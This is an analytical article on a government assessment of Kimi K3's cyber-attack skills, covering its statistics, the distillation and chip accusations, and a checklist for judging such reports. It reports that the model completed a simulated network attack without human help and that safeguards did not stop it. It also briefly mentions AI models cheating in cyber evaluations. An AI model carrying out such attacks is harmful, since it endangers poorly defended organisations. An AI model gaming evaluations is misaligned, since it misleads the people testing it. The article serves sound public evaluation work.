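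(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For one success in ten, this comes to (2.92 ± 2.67) / 13.84, or about 2% to 40%. The same formula gives about 31% to 83% for the American model, which succeeded six times in ten. The intervals overlap, so the comparison needs a closer look.

Fisher's exact test assumes that the two models are equally good and that luck decided which attempts succeeded. Seven of the 20 attempts succeeded, and there are 77,520 ways to choose which seven. In 2,220 of these, or 2.9%, Kimi K3 gets one success or none. Counting the equally lopsided results in its favour doubles this to about 6%. Many researchers treat a result as statistically significant only below 5%, so the difference between one in ten and six in ten is not quite significant by that standard.

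Against the model that succeeded seven times, the figure is about 2%, which would pass. But these two American models were the best of four that had completed the attack in earlier tests. Picking the best performers after seeing the results exaggerates the difference a little, because some of them were probably also lucky. The other two may not have done detectably better than Kimi K3.

The number of complete attacks, the average number of steps and the ExploitBench results all indicate that Kimi K3 is worse than the best American models at this task. But ten attempts are too few to show how large the difference is, so the test does not support a comparison as precise as "ten per cent against sixty".

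The result for full control on ExploitBench is much clearer. Zero successes in 41 tasks gives an interval of 0% to about 9%, while 20 in 41 gives about 34% to 64%. If both results came from equally good models, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in ten million times. (This treats the American average as if it were a single model's result, which makes no practical difference here.)

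One reason not to take the ten million literally is that all 41 tasks involve the same piece of software, so a model that lacked some particular knowledge about it could fail every task for the same reason. The result is very convincing evidence that Kimi K3 is worse at taking over this program, and good but weaker evidence that it is worse at writing exploits in general.

The limit of 100 million tokens may also have reduced Kimi K3's performance, since the AI Security Institute has found that larger limits raise success rates on cyber tasks. An attacker who uses more tokens might do better than the testers, with Kimi K3 or any other model.

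### Tenfold odds

On the chart of cyber skill, as in CAISI's earlier reports, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. The Decoder described this as a tenfold jump in probability, which can't be right, because a model that solves half of its tasks would then have a 500% chance of solving them.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with a 50% chance of success has odds of 1 to 1, and another 400 points raise these to 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. The same 400 points raise a 10% chance to about 53%. Multiplying the odds by ten is nearly the same as multiplying the chance by ten only for very difficult tasks, where a 1% chance becomes about 9%.

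The choice also affects how large a gap sounds. The leading American models' average score on ExploitBench is 2.4 times Kimi K3's. If we treat the scores as chances of success, the American models' odds of success are 3.2 to 1 and Kimi K3's are about 0.47 to 1, which makes the American odds almost seven times as high. An official who wanted the American lead to sound bigger could quote the odds without saying anything false.

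### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

The government's case has become stronger since July. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies compete with Moonshot, but each has customer records that nobody else can see.

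A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's development, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become hard to get. If that is true, Moonshot had been using data from Anthropic and OpenAI and benefiting from it. This is probably the best public evidence of distillation, although it comes from one anonymous person and concerns the company's practice in general.

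Kratsios made a narrower claim, about Fable and Kimi K3, but the dates cast some doubt on it. The export controls had kept Fable 5 offline for most of June, so the public could use it for less than three weeks before Kimi K3 came out.

That might still have been enough time to collect some useful data. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines how a model performs particular tasks. Moonshot could have added Fable's outputs late in that stage and collected outputs from older Claude models for much longer. But Fable is very unlikely to have contributed much to pretraining, the long and expensive stage that gives a model its basic abilities.

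Moonshot's denial doesn't settle the matter either. A company can redesign its model's architecture and also train the model on a competitor's answers, and both can improve performance. To find out how much each contributed, somebody would have to train the same model with and without the disputed data.

The Decoder argues that the cyber scores support the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyber-attacks, so a developer who copied Claude's answers would collect many on general knowledge and programming but few on exploits. The resulting model would be strong in general but weak at exploits, as Kimi K3 seems to be.

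This argument is ingenious, but many models that nobody had distilled from Fable would show the same pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out before Fable, was much closer to American models in mathematics than in cyber skills. A developer may also neglect exploits because its customers don't ask for them. If the pattern would appear 80% of the time with distillation and 60% of the time without it, someone who initially thought distillation was 50% likely should raise that estimate only to 57%.

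The comparisons behind the pattern also use different American models. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that in Moonshot's own benchmarks Kimi K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but trailed Fable 5. The institutes compared its cyber skills with those of "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", with the outside filters off. A model could easily beat Opus 4.8 overall and trail the most cyber-capable American models without being especially weak at hacking.

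If Kimi K3 had scored 76% on ExploitBench, its accusers could have said that only a copy of an American model would do so well. Since a high score and a low score could both be used to support the accusation, neither is strong evidence for it. Account records would be much better evidence, as would a set of distinctive mistakes that Fable makes and Kimi K3 repeats.

### Did Moonshot use restricted chips?

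Test scores also don't show how a developer got its chips, because a model gives the same answers whether the developer bought them legally, rented them or had them smuggled.

It is also unclear whether using GB300 chips would have broken any rule. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to them, and Moonshot does rent computing power from overseas providers, but the rule against such rentals dates only from November. Moonshot could have had access without breaking the rules in force if it rented GB300s lawfully installed in a foreign data centre. The case would be different if a supplier diverted the chips to China. The public evidence does not show which happened.

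Semafor's technology editor doubts the remedy more than the accusation. He argues that no government can stop software at the border, so the way to deal with the risks is to strengthen one's own defences. His argument is persuasive for the weights, which anyone could download after Moonshot published them, but less so for chips, which are physical objects. The November rule does nothing about Kimi K3 but may delay Kimi K4.

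### "It trails" and "it threatens"

Within two days, the administration said publicly that Kimi K3 was serious enough to justify a threat of sanctions and that it was behind the leading American models. Both statements can be true, because Moonshot could have copied an American model and still ended up with a worse one, and a worse model can do a lot of damage.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if somebody tells it to and gives it access. A success rate too low for a useful product can still be enough for an attacker, who can try many networks. If Kimi K3 succeeds 10% of the time, an attacker who tries ten such networks has about a 65% chance of at least one success. That chance is 18% at the lowest rate in the interval, 2%, and over 99% at the highest, 40%.

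Real attacks would be harder than this calculation implies. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it, and the testers did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. A company with a competent security team might stop most attempts early. Small organisations without one, such as a dental practice or a town council, have the most reason to worry.

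Kimi K3 was also the best open-weight model on these tests, ahead of GLM-5.2. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but the licence is unlikely to deter criminals. For attackers who want to avoid monitoring by a company, the relevant comparison is with other models that can run on private computers, and the same assessment shows progress among those models.

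The joint assessment did not cover cost, so investors who sold their shares because of cheap Chinese competition could not use it to judge whether they were right. Axios wrote on the day of the release that Kimi K3 might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put Kimi K3's average cost at $0.94 per task, about half that of Opus 4.8 ($1.80) but only 10% less than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04).

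The two statements do become a problem when an official uses whichever suits the occasion. Kimi K3 trailed the American models, and Lutnick cited the result as proof of American leadership. If it had matched them, the White House could have cited the result as proof of theft. The administration could have used either result, so its promotion of the report is no reason to trust or distrust the scores.

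### A checklist for such reports

The questions below cover each stage of a report, from the choice of model to the press release, and readers can ask them about any government assessment published during a trade dispute. A bad answer shows which conclusions the scores can't support, but it doesn't mean the scores are wrong.

1. Who chose the model, and who chose the date? The choice of Kimi K3 looks ordinary. In the days after its release, before the sanctions threat, the AI Security Institute had said that it intended to test the model once the weights were public. The date is harder to explain, because the joint assessment came out four days before the deadline for the weights. The institutes may have wanted to warn defenders in time, or somebody in Washington may have wanted a result that week. Nothing public shows which. By late November the British institute's list of publications included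 no later test of Kimi K3, so the fuller one it had planned has apparently not appeared.

2. What did the testers measure, and what did they leave out? They measured skill at cyber-attacks and observed that the safeguards did not prevent them. They did not report on hijacking, biology, political content or general ability. A bank that is thinking of using Kimi K3 as an agent needs to know how easily a malicious email could hijack it, and would have to find that out elsewhere.

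3. Which models did they compare it with, by name? They named GLM-5.2 but not the leading American models, as Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out. This is the assessment's most avoidable weakness. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, did name its American comparators. Without names, readers can't tell whether Kimi K3 trails models that anyone can buy or only models that a few approved organisations can use.

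4. How many tasks and attempts were there? Forty-one tasks were enough to show that Kimi K3 is worse at gaining full control. Ten attempts at one simulated network were enough to show that it can complete the attack, but not how often. The institutes deserve credit for calling the results preliminary and for printing error bars on their charts.

5. Who else signed, and what did they have to lose? The co-signatory was British, and Britain had little to lose by criticising a Chinese model. The institutes do not say who ran which test. The British signature is still useful in another way, because UK AISI published its own summary: Kimi K3 "trails leading US frontier closed weight models on cyber capability". Readers can compare this with what American officials claimed.

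6. Can outsiders check the data? They can partly do so. ExploitBench is public and so are Kimi K3's weights, so a university with enough computers could repeat that test. It could not repeat the American half, which needed models with the filters off. The institutes published no logs, although UK AISI had reported two days earlier that it found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Logs would show whether any model had cheated here and whether the testers had noticed. NIST also modified the page five hours after publishing it and updated it again on 12 August, with no list of changes. The edits may have been trivial, but readers who cite the page should give the date of the version they used.

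7. How far is the press line from the report? Lutnick credited the report to CAISI and took it to show that Kimi K3 was behind America's leading models. He left out the British institute, the word "preliminary" and the fact that the tests covered only cyber skills. His conclusion may well be true in general, since Moonshot's own benchmarks put Kimi K3 behind Fable 5, but the joint assessment can't establish it. He also left out the finding that mattered most to people outside the industry, that a model anyone would soon be able to download had completed a simulated attack on a company network without human help.
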